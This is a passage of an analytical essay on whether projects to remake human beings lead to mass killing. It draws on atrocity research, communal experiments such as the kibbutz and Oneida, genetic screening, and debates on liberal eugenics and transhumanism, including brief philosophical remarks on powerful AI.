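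War is the other obvious explanation, but it doesn't account for every case. The Nazi killing of adult patients and the mass shooting of Jews both began with invasions, and the Khmer Rouge came to power through a civil war. War gives governments real enemies and helps them hide what they do. But the Great Leap Forward began in a country that was largely at peace, and most wars end without anyone trying to exterminate civilians.

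Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, argues that the critics of utopia have misunderstood the killers. Leaders who order mass killings mostly believe that they are defending something. They take ideas familiar to every army and police force, such as threat, crime and duty, and push them to an extreme. Building on an earlier article, *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014), he lists six claims that such leaders make:

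- the victims are dangerous
- they are guilty of serious crimes
- they do not belong to the community
- killing them is brave and dutiful
- the killing will bring great benefits later
- there is no alternative.

Those who carry out the killing need not be fanatics. Leader Maynard notes that, in a century of cases, only a small minority seem to have killed because they would have been shot for refusing. Many half-believed the official story, and others went along because everyone around them acted as if it were true.

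His examples include the British and American bombing of German and Japanese cities, which killed hundreds of thousands of civilians and had nothing to do with creating a New Man. He also discusses the Ottoman government, which feared during the First World War that Armenians would side with Russia. The vast majority did not, and other European empires had similar fears about their minorities without trying to annihilate them. Fear alone was therefore not enough to cause the killing, but Ottoman leaders already held beliefs about Armenians that made extermination look like self-defence.

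In a review of *Ideology and mass killing*, Peak (2023) takes the book to show that totalitarian ideologies are not necessary for this kind of politics. That seems right, but they could still be a cause of it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though nonsmokers also get the disease.

Leader Maynard's account fits Stalin's executions better than it fits the famines. Most of the executions came in 1937 and 1938, when collectivisation was over and Stalin feared war and traitors at home. Many of the famine deaths fall outside Leader Maynard's subject, which is organised violence aimed at civilians. Popper and Scott explain those deaths better, because officials were carrying out a plan and few people dared to report its effects.

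Fear and the wish to remake people are also hard to separate. A peasant who stays out of a collective farm is a danger only to a government that has decided everyone must join one. Leader Maynard accepts something close to this when he says that what leaders try to secure depends on what they think their community is for. So a plan to transform everybody can lead a government to see farmers who refuse to join as enemies, and its fear of them can lead it to kill them.

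### A statistical test

The political scientist Barbara Harff tried to measure which conditions make such killing likely, in a study the CIA commissioned in 1998. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or rival authority went on to commit genocide or politicide, her word for the attempted destruction of a group defined mainly by its political opposition. She estimated how much each of several conditions multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide.

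One of the six conditions in her final model was an "exclusionary ideology", a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. By her estimates, a country in crisis had a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide or politicide with none of the six conditions, 6.9 per cent with an exclusionary ideology alone, and 90 per cent with all six. The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to killing and 66 of the 91 that did not.

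Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a flaw in the timing of Harff's measurements. For crises that ended in killing, Harff measured conditions in the year before the killing, which nobody could have identified in advance. For the others, she measured them around the start of the crisis. When Hazlett measured them all in the year before the crisis began, two of the six conditions no longer predicted killing.

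| Condition | Odds of killing in Harff's model | After Hazlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.4 times higher | 4.6 times higher |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 times higher | 3.7 times higher |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.4 times higher | No clear effect |
| Ruling group from an ethnic minority | 2.6 times higher | No clear effect |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 times higher | Somewhat stronger effect |
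| More upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.7 times higher | About the same |

Ideology and autocracy therefore both matter, even among countries already in crisis. But Harff's category covers much more than the wish to remake people. She included strict Marxist-Leninists, apartheid South Africa, the anticommunist military governments of Taiwan and South Korea, and Turkey's secular nationalists. These governments all believed that certain people should be shut out or got rid of, so the result supports Bauman's point about weeds more than Popper's point about blueprints.

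The study also leaves out most of the killing that the critics of utopia had in mind. It starts in 1955, after Hitler and Stalin. It does not count the famine of the Great Leap Forward, because Harff required evidence that the authorities intended to destroy a group. And since it covers only countries already in crisis, it could understate the danger of governments that try to transform society. If a government provokes a revolt by seizing farms and then massacres the rebels, the analysis starts with the revolt and leaves out the seizures that caused it.

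The sample is also small. Hazlett had only 33 cases of killing after merging some that overlapped. He then built his own models, in which threatened governments use genocide as a weapon, and added measures such as military strength and steel production. His estimate of how much an exclusionary ideology multiplied the odds of killing rose from 3.7 times to about 18, and then to about 55. The direction of the effect may be right, but its size is unreliable, because adding a few variables increased the estimate fifteenfold.

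### Comparing the cases

The aim of remaking people was neither enough to cause mass killing nor necessary for it. Some governments that had the aim did not kill on a large scale, and some that lacked it did.

| | Mass killing | Little or no mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Government tried to remake people | Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Nazi Germany | Tanzania in the 1970s; Sweden's sterilisation programme |
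| No such aim | Indonesia, 1965–66; Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War | Botswana since 1966, and most other governments |

Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, wanted peasants to move from scattered homesteads into villages and farm partly in common. He called this *ujamaa*, or familyhood, and wrote in 1962 that socialism was an attitude of mind. For some years he insisted that nobody could be forced into a village. Most people stayed where they were, and in 1973 he made the move compulsory. Scott estimates that officials relocated at least five million people over the next three years. Some officials burned houses so the owners could not go back. Harvests fell, partly because of drought and partly because people now lived too far from their fields.

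Tanzania had no mass killing, and no famine on the Soviet or Chinese scale. It imported food when its harvests failed, whereas Stalin and Mao continued to export grain while peasants starved. Scott attributes the milder outcome to a fairly weak state, leaders who were unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and peasants who were good at slipping away or trading in secret. Nyerere had also rejected the idea of class war from the start, so Tanzanian officials had no equivalent of the kulak to hunt for.

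It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Ethiopia is a rough comparison. In the mid-1980s its Marxist military government moved about 600,000 people from the north to the south-west. Estimates of the deaths start at around 50,000. The two governments had similar ideas about resettling peasants, but Ethiopia's was fighting several rebel movements and had already murdered thousands of its opponents.

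In Indonesia, a group of army officers kidnapped and killed six generals on the night of 30 September 1965. General Suharto blamed the Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed party members and people they took for sympathisers. Harff puts the deaths at 500,000 to a million and classes the killing as retributive, her term for cases where a government destroys an opponent's supporters during or after a conflict. Suharto wanted to destroy a rival and take power, and he could do both without aiming to remake people.

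But he did have an ideology. Harff counts his later doctrine, "Pancasila Democracy", as exclusionary, and his government held thousands of suspected communists for years on the prison island of Buru, where it claimed to be re-educating them. Indonesia therefore shows that mass killing does not require a utopian aim, but it leaves open whether mass killing requires some belief about who deserves to die. Many governments have killed to keep power or gain land. *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically*, a 2022 dissertation from the University of Chicago, sorts mass killings by political aim into six types, including coercive, repressive and expansionary ones.

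The table cannot show how much the aim raised the risk, because writers on this subject usually start from the massacres. Suppose that five of fifteen murderous governments had wanted to remake people. The aim would look extremely dangerous if only six governments in history had ever held it, but fairly safe if a hundred had. Nobody has a complete list of such governments, partly because the peaceful failures are easy to forget and partly because it is unclear whether to include, for example, the many governments whose education ministers hoped to produce better citizens.

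The cases also influenced each other. Mao copied Stalin's collective farms, and the Khmer Rouge promised a "super great leap forward". Counting the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia as three independent tests therefore overstates the support for the argument from utopia. This influence also makes Tanzania especially informative, because Nyerere admired China and borrowed from its example, but not its methods of dealing with class enemies.

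The most plausible conclusion is that the aim of remaking people made mass killing more likely, mainly where rulers also believed that some people were enemies of the future and nobody could stop the rulers from acting on that belief. The pessimist has a stronger case about coercion. Every government in the top row of the table, even the mild ones, used force or legal compulsion after finding that too few people would change by themselves. But every example in that row is a state with police, so groups without such powers need to be tested separately.

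### The defence of revolutionary force

Leon Trotsky defended revolutionary violence in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), written in exile in Mexico while Stalin's agents were hunting him. Liberals had said that he and Stalin shared a morality because both thought the end justified the means. Trotsky replied that only an end can justify a means, but that "the end in its turn needs to be justified". His own end was to increase humanity's power over nature and abolish the power of one person over another. He denied that this end permitted every means. He argued that revolutionaries must not lie to workers or make them worship a leader, because workers treated this way would be less able to free themselves.

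Trotsky's best example is slavery. He thought it absurd to condemn a slave who uses violence to break his chains as harshly as the owner who uses violence to keep him in them, and most people would agree. The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers and ended the enslavement of about four million people. Anyone who says that force can never improve a society has to explain why those people should have waited for slavery to end peacefully.

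But ending slavery differs from creating a New Man. A freed slave can tell that he is free, and he does not first have to become a different kind of person. Trotsky's superman was generations away, so nobody in 1920 could check whether shooting a hostage had brought his arrival any closer. In the same essay, Trotsky defended a 1919 decree under which the Bolsheviks took the relatives of army officers hostage. The philosopher John Dewey, who had led an inquiry that cleared Trotsky of Stalin's charges, objected that Trotsky did not follow his own principle that means must really lead to their end. Following it would require examining what each means does in practice. Dewey argued that Trotsky had instead deduced class war from a supposed law of history and assumed that it would lead to liberation. This objection is strong, and the Soviet record supports it.

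A more recent dispute concerns the sociologist Steve Fuller, who supports transhumanism. The blogger Rick Searle, in Utopia or Dystopia's *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, reads Fuller's essays as a call for a revolutionary vanguard that would push society towards radical technological change, violently if necessary, to make a new form of human being possible. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Veronika Lipińska take a milder position. They try to rehabilitate eugenics as a science, but they also argue that the state should encourage people to take risks with new technology and compensate those who are harmed. The call for violence should therefore be treated as Searle's interpretation.

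Searle answers that the Soviet case is a poor model even on its own terms. Stalin was copying an industrial revolution that had already happened elsewhere, and he thought he had to crush the classes in its way. Biotechnology and artificial intelligence are advancing in many countries at once, and opinion about them does not divide neatly by class or religion. Searle also expects talk of useful violence to attract "sadists and kooks", whose attacks would turn the public against transhumanism. He argues that a state has to promote modernisation but also protect people from it, so that they do not become parts in a machine.

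The point about copying is the weakest of these because it depends on circumstances. If one country moved far ahead, others might feel the same pressure to catch up that Stalin described in 1931. Searle also concedes too much when he says that Russia needed a strong state to overcome the nobility and clergy. The revolution had already dispossessed both by 1929, and collectivisation crushed peasants. His point about protection is stronger, since it would apply even if violence did speed up technology.

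### The wish to control the future

In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who want to save the future can end up sounding like those who tried to control it. He borrows the Chinese terms yang, for active control, and yin, for letting things be. He discusses writers who expect very powerful AI, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky does not trust nature, or intelligence as such, to produce anything good. Carlsmith shares much of this mistrust, but he notices that it easily leads to a desire to control everything.

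The blogger Scott Alexander argued that uncontrolled competition gradually destroys whatever people value, because those who sacrifice their values for power tend to win. He wrote that the only escape is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe" who will look after human values. The image is also Bauman's, but Alexander uses it as a recommendation. He acknowledged that when one authority coordinates everything, "you risk Stalin". Carlsmith concludes that Alexander was willing to run a good deal of that risk.

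In a second essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith shows how the reasoning can turn against other people. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful being with slightly wrong goals would produce a worthless future. But human beings differ in what they value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe full of identical blissful experiences, which Yudkowsky would regard as a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, and someone or something will eventually gain that much power, each person has a reason to fear everyone else's control of the future and to want it for himself. He should even distrust his future self, because reading a book might change his values.

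Carlsmith does not attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he doubts several of the premises. But he thinks the argument leads toward that conclusion, and that a person who reasons so abstractly can forget what we have learned from history about dictators. In his view, people with different values manage to live together because nobody has enough power to impose a complete plan on the rest, and laws, rivals and shared habits get in the way of anyone who tries.

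A balance of power also has limits. Carlsmith points out that dividing power among many AIs might not protect people if none of the AIs cared about them, since humans could be too weak to bargain for a place in that world. He thinks decent people need enough power to protect themselves, which is much less than the power to decide what everyone else becomes.

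## Have people tried to remake themselves without force?

Some communities without police or prisons have also tried to create a new kind of person. Their founders had to attract members and could not stop them from leaving, so they could ask for only as much change as people would accept.

### The kibbutz

In 1910 young Jewish socialists from Eastern Europe founded Degania, the first kibbutz, near the Sea of Galilee. A kibbutz is a communal village that its members run democratically. The founders hoped to raise people who would care more about the group than about themselves. Members owned no private property, ate together in a dining hall and received equal allowances whatever their work. By 1952 about 69,000 people, more than 5 per cent of Israel's Jewish population, lived on kibbutzim.

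Kibbutz members joined by choice, but some of them benefited from force against others. Some kibbutzim stood on land from which the buyers had removed Arab tenants, and others took over the fields of villages whose Palestinian inhabitants had fled or been expelled in the 1948 war.

The kibbutz founders relied on child-rearing to produce the new person. Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, explain that the founders wanted it to discourage individualism, make women equal to men and prepare children for communal life. Children lived with others their own age in a children's house, where caregivers fed, washed and taught them, and they spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents. At night two women watched over every child under 12 in the kibbutz, partly by intercom, and a different pair took over each week. None of the 183 societies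 in a worldwide sample had infants sleep away from their parents. Shapira Berman, a therapist who spent her early childhood in this system, remembers beautiful days and lonely, terrifying nights.

The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who studied a kibbutz in the early 1950s, thought its children often felt rejected by their caregivers and became withdrawn with outsiders, but grew into capable adults. Later researchers mostly agreed. The psychologist Albert Rabin tested kibbutz children in the 1950s and helped interview them again twenty years later. As adults, they were about as well educated as people from less communal villages and did as well in marriage, though they seemed to find close friendship harder.

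The best evidence of harm concerns where the children slept. In one study that Aviezer and colleagues describe, researchers briefly separated infants from their mothers and watched how they responded when their mothers returned. Securely attached infants show their distress openly and accept comfort. Of the 23 infants who slept in children's houses, 48 per cent were securely attached, compared with 80 per cent of the 25 kibbutz infants who slept at home. The samples were small, and the kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping were also more strictly socialist. But the two groups had similar temperaments and daytime care, and an earlier study of 85 infants in children's houses had also found a low rate of secure attachment, 59 per cent.

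Communal life does not seem to have made people less selfish in general. Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis (2006) had kibbutz members and city residents play a game in which two anonymous players did best if both left money in a shared pot. Kibbutz members cooperated more with one another than with city residents, and they treated city residents no better than city residents treated each other. They had apparently learned loyalty to the kibbutz, but the founders had hoped for a broader change.

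Some members had doubts about communal sleeping as early as the 1950s, and mothers later led the campaign to end it. As kibbutzim grew richer, they could build family homes with room for children. By the early 1990s only 3 of about 260 still had children sleep apart from their parents. Spiro had expected to see a culture change human nature, but after going back in the 1970s he concluded that the reverse had happened. In his view, women wanted their children back because of needs that a communal upbringing had not removed. But the kibbutz was a poor test of this, because men hardly ever worked as caregivers. Aviezer and colleagues note that many women turned to motherhood because they were frustrated with the jobs open to them.

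Equal pay lasted longer, although skilled members could always earn more elsewhere. Of 1,577 adults in a census sample who lived in kibbutzim in 1983, 343 had left by 1995, and the better educated were more likely to leave. In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky finds that a kibbutz's wealth discouraged members from leaving, because they would lose their share of it, including their homes. A debt crisis in the late 1980s reduced the value of that share, and in the 1990s Israel's technology firms offered good salaries. People born in a kibbutz also believed in its ideals less strongly than the founders, who had chosen those ideals.

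From the late 1990s most kibbutzim let members keep much of what they earned, a change that required 75 per cent of the votes at a general meeting. By 2004 only about 15 per cent still shared all income equally. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, compared surveys from kibbutzim that made the change at different times. Afterwards, members viewed unequal wages more favourably and joint ownership less favourably, but they also gave more support to a safety net for weaker members. Opinions had started to shift about two years before each reform, while members were debating it, so some of the shift may have helped cause the reform.

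Kibbutz members debated both practices and voted to give them up. A kibbutz that was losing members had to offer them a life they liked better, whereas Soviet officials forced peasants back when they left the collective farms in 1930.

### Planned births at Oneida

The Oneida Community, a Christian commune in New York State, began a breeding programme in 1869, nearly forty years before Indiana passed the first sterilisation law. Its leader, John Humphrey Noyes, taught that Christ had already returned and that people could live without sin. His followers, nearly 300 at the peak, shared their property and practised "complex marriage", in which every man was married to every woman. To prevent pregnancy, men avoided ejaculating.

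Noyes called his programme stirpiculture, from the Latin for stock, and hoped it would produce a spiritually superior race. Prince (2017), in *Stirpiculture*, describes the pledges that 53 women and 38 men signed. The women offered to be "martyrs to science" and gave up any rights or feelings about childbearing that might hinder Noyes's choice of partners. Couples applied for permission to have a child. Noyes and his advisers decided, though for a time a committee of six men and six women did so instead. The programme produced 58 children in ten years. Wonderley (2013), in *Oneida Community Gender Relations*, counts 41 mothers and 40 fathers. Noyes fathered nine of the children. At eighteen months, the programme's children moved permanently into a children's house because the community disapproved of special love between parent and child.

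In some ways members had a good deal of freedom. The committee turned down only 9 of 51 applications, and when it did, Wonderley reports, it tried to find a partner the applicants would accept. It did not punish couples who had a child without permission. It refused Mary Jones and Victor Hawley and told them to separate. Jones gave birth to a stillborn child by another man before she and Hawley eventually left together.

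But Noyes had enormous power over people who believed that he spoke for God. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Oneida Community Timeline* records that his closest followers pledged in 1846 to submit to him "in all things spiritual and temporal". *Free Love in Utopia* (Foster, 2002) cites a follower who watched Noyes for three weeks, found that nobody offered an opinion until Noyes had given his, and broke with him. Foster adds that Noyes let people he trusted run things in their own way. In 1874 Noyes told Tirzah Miller, his niece and lover, that he thought it his duty to have a child with her to concentrate the family's blood, and she replied that she would like that.

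Miller had grown up among Noyes's followers, so it is hard to know how much her agreement meant. According to the Social Welfare History Project's *The Oneida Community*, older men often introduced young women to sex, and Noyes often decided who should pair with whom. A young woman raised there had never chosen the system, and if she refused, she risked her standing with her family and church in the only home she knew. Swedish officials got women to sign sterilisation forms by controlling something the women needed, and Noyes controlled even more of what his followers needed. The programme used no physical force, but many participants had no real alternative.

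The community broke up within a generation. Young members it had sent to Yale came back doubting its religion, and couples resented having to ask permission to have children. A professor at a nearby college led a campaign against the community's sexual practices. In June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada to avoid arrest, and in August the members voted to give up complex marriage. Thirty-eight couples married within four months. The commune became a company, which later became known for its silverware.

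The children were healthier than the national average, but Noyes's son Theodore, a doctor who had sat on the committee, gave most of the credit to good sanitation. With 58 children and no comparison group, nobody could tell whether choosing the parents had made any difference.

### The Repository for Germinal Choice

Hermann Muller, whose breeding scheme Stalin had rejected, found a backer in the 1960s in Robert Graham, an American who had made a fortune from plastic spectacle lenses. They planned a sperm bank but quarrelled because Muller thought Graham valued intelligence too much and cooperativeness too little. Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in California in 1980, thirteen years after Muller's death.

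Graham first asked Nobel laureates in science to donate to his sperm bank. Only one donor, the physicist William Shockley, admitted to it publicly, and his racial theories gave the bank a bad name. No child was born from a laureate's sperm, and Graham turned to younger scientists and other successful men. Women chose a donor from a catalogue that described his achievements, health and looks. By the time the bank closed in 1999, two years after Graham died, they had had a little over 200 children this way, compared with about 70 million babies born to Americans in the same period.

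In *The Genius Factory* (2005), the journalist David Plotz describes meeting some of the children. Several were outstanding students and others were fairly ordinary. This is weak evidence about the donors' genes, since the families who talked to him were not a random sample, and a mother who seeks out a brilliant donor will probably also care a lot about schooling. Plotz thinks the catalogue mattered more than the children did. Most doctors had previously picked a donor for their patients, but other sperm banks then began to let women choose from detailed descriptions.

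These women were much freer than the women at Oneida. They could use another sperm bank, adopt or change their minds, and Graham did not control their homes or beliefs. Muller had expected to see results within twenty years. Graham's bank lasted almost that long, but very few women wanted what it offered.

### Screening for Tay-Sachs disease

Tay-Sachs is a recessive disease that destroys nerve cells. Babies with it seem healthy at first, then lose their sight and the ability to move, and usually die before age five. In 1971 the doctor Michael Kaback began offering Jewish communities around Baltimore and Washington a blood test for carriers, with help from rabbis and volunteers. By 2000 about 1.4 million people worldwide had taken the test, and the number of Jewish babies born with Tay-Sachs in the United States and Canada had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

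It worked so quickly because only a few couples had to do anything. About one in 30 Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, carries the variant. If carriers marry at random, both partners are carriers in

1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900

of couples. Each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting the variant from both parents, so the disease affects one birth in 3,600. Among 90,000 couples with two children each, 100 couples are at risk, and without a test they would have about 50 affected children. They can avoid this by testing each pregnancy and ending the affected ones, by using a donor, or by adopting. The other 89,900 couples can have children as usual. If every couple at risk acts on the result, the disease disappears in a single generation.

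The variant, however, remains about as common as before. Children with Tay-Sachs die too young to have children of their own, so preventing their births does not stop any copies from reaching a later generation. If carriers avoided marrying each other, the variant would last slightly longer than it would without screening, because no copies would be lost in children who died. A eugenicist would have needed thousands of years to remove such a variant from the population, whereas parents who want a healthy child need only learn whether they carry it.

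Screening was voluntary, but some people were freer to refuse than others. Josef Ekstein, a New York rabbi who had lost four children to Tay-Sachs, founded Dor Yeshorim in 1983. It tests young Orthodox Jews and gives each a number instead of a result. Before getting engaged, a couple submit both numbers and learn only whether they are a safe match. This avoids abortion, which some people regard as killing, and nobody finds out who is a carrier. But in communities where families expect the test, a young person who refuses it may find it hard to marry.

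Several American states handled sickle-cell disease worse in the early 1970s by making carrier screening compulsory, mostly for Black people. No practical prenatal test existed yet, so carriers could do little with their results, and some lost jobs or insurance because of them.

### Changing governments without violence

People have also changed whole countries without weapons. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak and clearly helped to bring that about. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones.

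Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average violent one. Soldiers and officials become less willing to obey orders because a crowd of that size includes their relatives and neighbours. In Manila in February 1986, civilians blocked the tanks of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, much of the army changed sides, and he fled after four days.

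People may choose nonviolence where a government is already weak, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for differences between countries and still found an advantage, but they could not include movements that the police crushed before anyone noticed them. Many campaigns they classed as nonviolent also involved some rioting. The figures are good evidence that unarmed movements can often win, but weaker evidence that choosing nonviolence doubles a movement's chances.

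Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth (2020) found that they had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. Recent movements have been smaller and have relied more on street protests, which harm a government less than a general strike does. Rulers have also become better at dividing and outlasting them.

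These campaigns replaced rulers and institutions, which is much easier than changing human nature. A Filipino who wanted Marcos gone did not have to become less selfish or raise his children differently. A peaceful campaign also doesn't guarantee a peaceful successor. Chenoweth and Stephan count the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a nonviolent success, but the clerics who took power executed thousands of opponents and closed the universities for up to three years to make them Islamic.

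### Depth, speed and leaving

| | Depth of change | Speed | Could people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutz | Deep in work, property and family life, slight in character | Immediate for founders, but later generations undid much of it | Yes, but they lost their home and their share of the property |
| Oneida | Deep in marriage and parenthood, no known effect on heredity | Ten years, then abandoned | Yes, but at the cost of home, livelihood and often faith |
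| Repository for Germinal Choice | Possibly some effect on individual children, none on the population | A little over 200 births in 19 years | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Tay-Sachs screening | One disease | A fall of over 90 per cent in about 30 years | Yes, though some Orthodox Jews faced pressure to take part |
| Nonviolent campaigns | Governments and laws | Often a few years or less | Protesters could go home, but everyone had to live under the new government |

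The quick successes required little of people. A blood test takes a few minutes, and a protester can go back to ordinary life once the dictator has gone. Members of the kibbutz and Oneida willingly gave up property and much of family life. The difficulties came with the next generation, who had not chosen the experiment and could not be forced to continue it.

These experiments stayed peaceful because members could leave, but that also makes them a poor guide to what a whole society would accept. Kibbutz members were always a small minority of Israelis, and the Oneida Community never had more than about 300 members. People who disliked the idea mostly stayed away, and many who came to dislike it moved out. They could leave because there was an ordinary society nearby to move to.

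## Could human beings turn into their successors by free choice?

Tay-Sachs screening spread because couples wanted healthy children, and no government had to plan it. Transhumanists think that people with stronger techniques could change the whole species in much the same way. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that adults should have broad discretion over which technologies they use on themselves, and that parents should normally decide which ones to use when having children. Bostrom thinks enough of these choices might eventually make our descendants posthuman.

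Suppose a couple picks an embryo with a low risk of diabetes. Their daughter grows up, takes a drug that improves her memory, and has a son with an edited gene that slows ageing. His children choose other changes. Twenty generations later, the family's descendants live for three hundred years and learn a language in a week, although none of their ancestors set out to produce such people. The earlier generations died of old age, as they would have done anyway. Families who wanted none of these changes also have descendants, who live in the same neighbourhoods. Nobody has killed or threatened anyone, so the succession is peaceful.

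Some philosophers defend leaving such choices to parents under the name "liberal eugenics", which Nicholas Agar used as the title of an article in 1998. They distinguish it from the state programmes mainly by who decides. German and American officials imposed one idea of a fit person, whereas Agar wanted the state to stay neutral about what makes a good life and let parents choose. Robert Nozick had already imagined a "genetic supermarket" in 1974, and thought its great virtue was that it involved "no centralized decision fixing the future human type(s)". Bostrom likewise regards the coercive programmes of the last century as thoroughly discredited, and concludes that governments should not restrict reproductive freedom. He thinks anyone who wants to influence other people's choices should use information, debate and education.

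*From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Allen Buchanan and three other philosophers, concludes that the central wrong of the old eugenics was unfairness, because the people it harmed got none of its benefits. Carrie Buck lost the chance to have more children for the sake of a future population that was meant to exclude them. Parents who choose an embryo, by contrast, hope that their own child will benefit.

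This distinction is sound, but it requires more than repealing the old laws, because how free liberal eugenics is depends on the alternatives people have. An insurer could refuse to cover the children of parents who had declined a test, which would put parents under the kind of pressure that Swedish officials used.

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, fears that people would degrade themselves without being forced. He predicts that technical mastery of human nature will turn man into "a contented cow", and cites Nietzsche's last man and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers deliberately stunt them and train them not to want independence, and parents who were free to choose could refuse this for their children. Bostrom is right about the novel, but Kass could still be right that many people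 would choose contentment if someone sold it. That outcome would be sad, though not violent.

### Would the altered and the unaltered fight?

Three health lawyers, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, argue that free choice could end in genocide.

1. Scientists who can clone people will try to alter the genes and produce "better" children.
2. If they succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge.
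3. Its members will probably see ordinary people as inferior, and "fit for slavery or slaughter".
4. Ordinary people may see the new species as a threat and kill its members first, if they can.
5. Genocide is therefore a predictable risk, and experiments that alter the species are potential weapons of mass destruction.

The three lawyers base the second step on the work of the biologist Lee Silver, who expected parents to buy genetic advantages as they now buy early schooling, until humanity had split into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". They call equal access "pie in the sky" in a world where fewer than one person in ten could get modern medical care. They rely on history for the third and fourth steps. In an earlier essay, *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, Annas goes back to the Crusades, when people killed those they had labelled subhuman and thought it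 a holy act. The three lawyers propose a treaty that would require every country to criminalize starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

Bostrom replies that one group might at any time decide to slaughter another, and that societies have laws and police to prevent it. These work even though citizens already differ greatly in strength and intelligence. The tallest ninety per cent of people could in principle gang up and kill the shortest ten per cent, but they never do. He also doubts that two species would form, since people would choose different enhancements in different amounts, and the enhanced would overlap with the unenhanced.

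The first step has partly come true without cloning, since companies already sell parents a choice among embryos. The second step is much weaker. Suppose a family has an inherited advantage of 16 IQ points, spread over many genes. If a daughter marries an average man, their children inherit about 8 of those points on average. After two more such marriages, about 2 points are left. Silver's two species could form only if altered people married each other for many generations or kept buying new advantages that made mixed marriages infertile. Even societies with harsh laws against intermarriage have produced many children of mixed descent.

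But the third step does not require the second. The killers in Rwanda belonged to the same species as their victims, and often to the same church. Bostrom's point about overlap is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a government can sort people into groups even when the differences between them are continuous. Nazi officials used parish registers to classify people as Jews by their grandparents, and fertility clinics would hold far better records. Height is also a poor comparison, because tall people do not think of themselves as a people, while altered people who shared schools, neighbourhoods and a belief in their own superiority might.

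Contempt between groups is common, however, and rarely leads to genocide. Genocide usually depends on whether rulers regard some group as an enemy and whether anyone can stop them, which the lawyers leave out. Bostrom's laws and police could restrain people who were somewhat cleverer or healthier than their neighbours. They would be less useful if altered people became so much more capable that they supplied all the judges and generals. He partly concedes this when he discusses a being that could take over the planet alone, and says its creator would have to make sure it was humane. Whether a much stronger party would have reasons to attack is a question about power in general, including the power of machines.

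The fourth step is more worrying in the near future than the third. The first altered people will be a small number of children, and an angry majority could easily hurt them. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that such children might lose their rights. Yet the treaty would also make each child evidence of an international crime, which could make other people more hostile to them. The argument still shows a real danger that either group could persecute the other, and that this danger grows as the gap between them widens and the law weakens, but this is far from enough to make genocide predictable.

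### Children whom others have designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to liberal eugenics because an embryo, unlike an adult who takes a memory drug, cannot agree to be changed. Parents also shape children by raising them, but a teenager can argue with her upbringing and throw much of it off, which she cannot do with an edited gene. Habermas feared that a person who knew her parents had programmed her would find it harder to see her life as her own, and that she and they could never quite be equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since one can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

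Bostrom answers that a child whose genes were chosen for her would have exactly as much choice as if chance had selected them, and more if the changes made her healthier or more talented. In the 1970s people wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, would suffer badly when they learned how they were conceived. Bostrom also asks whether anyone would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women if it made their children musical. The philosopher Hans Jonas had warned of "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do and could undo whatever they disliked.

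Bostrom shows that a designed child need not have fewer options, but he does not fully address Habermas's worry about the relationship between parent and child. A father who has paid for musical genes may resent it when his son gives up the violin, and the son will know why. This already happens in families that have paid only for lessons, so the harm probably depends more on the father than on the method. The reply to Jonas is optimistic for anyone born soon, because reversing the change in an adult would mean altering trillions of cells.

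The objection also applies better to editing than to choosing among embryos. If parents had chosen a different embryo, a different child would have been born, so the child they chose cannot complain that they changed her. No child consents to her genes, whether her parents planned them or not. In Manzocco's interview *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, Sorgner recalls that Habermas linked transhumanism with Nietzschean breeding fantasies. Sorgner accepts that transhumanists favour a liberal eugenics, and thinks much of it is morally justified.

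### Post-persons

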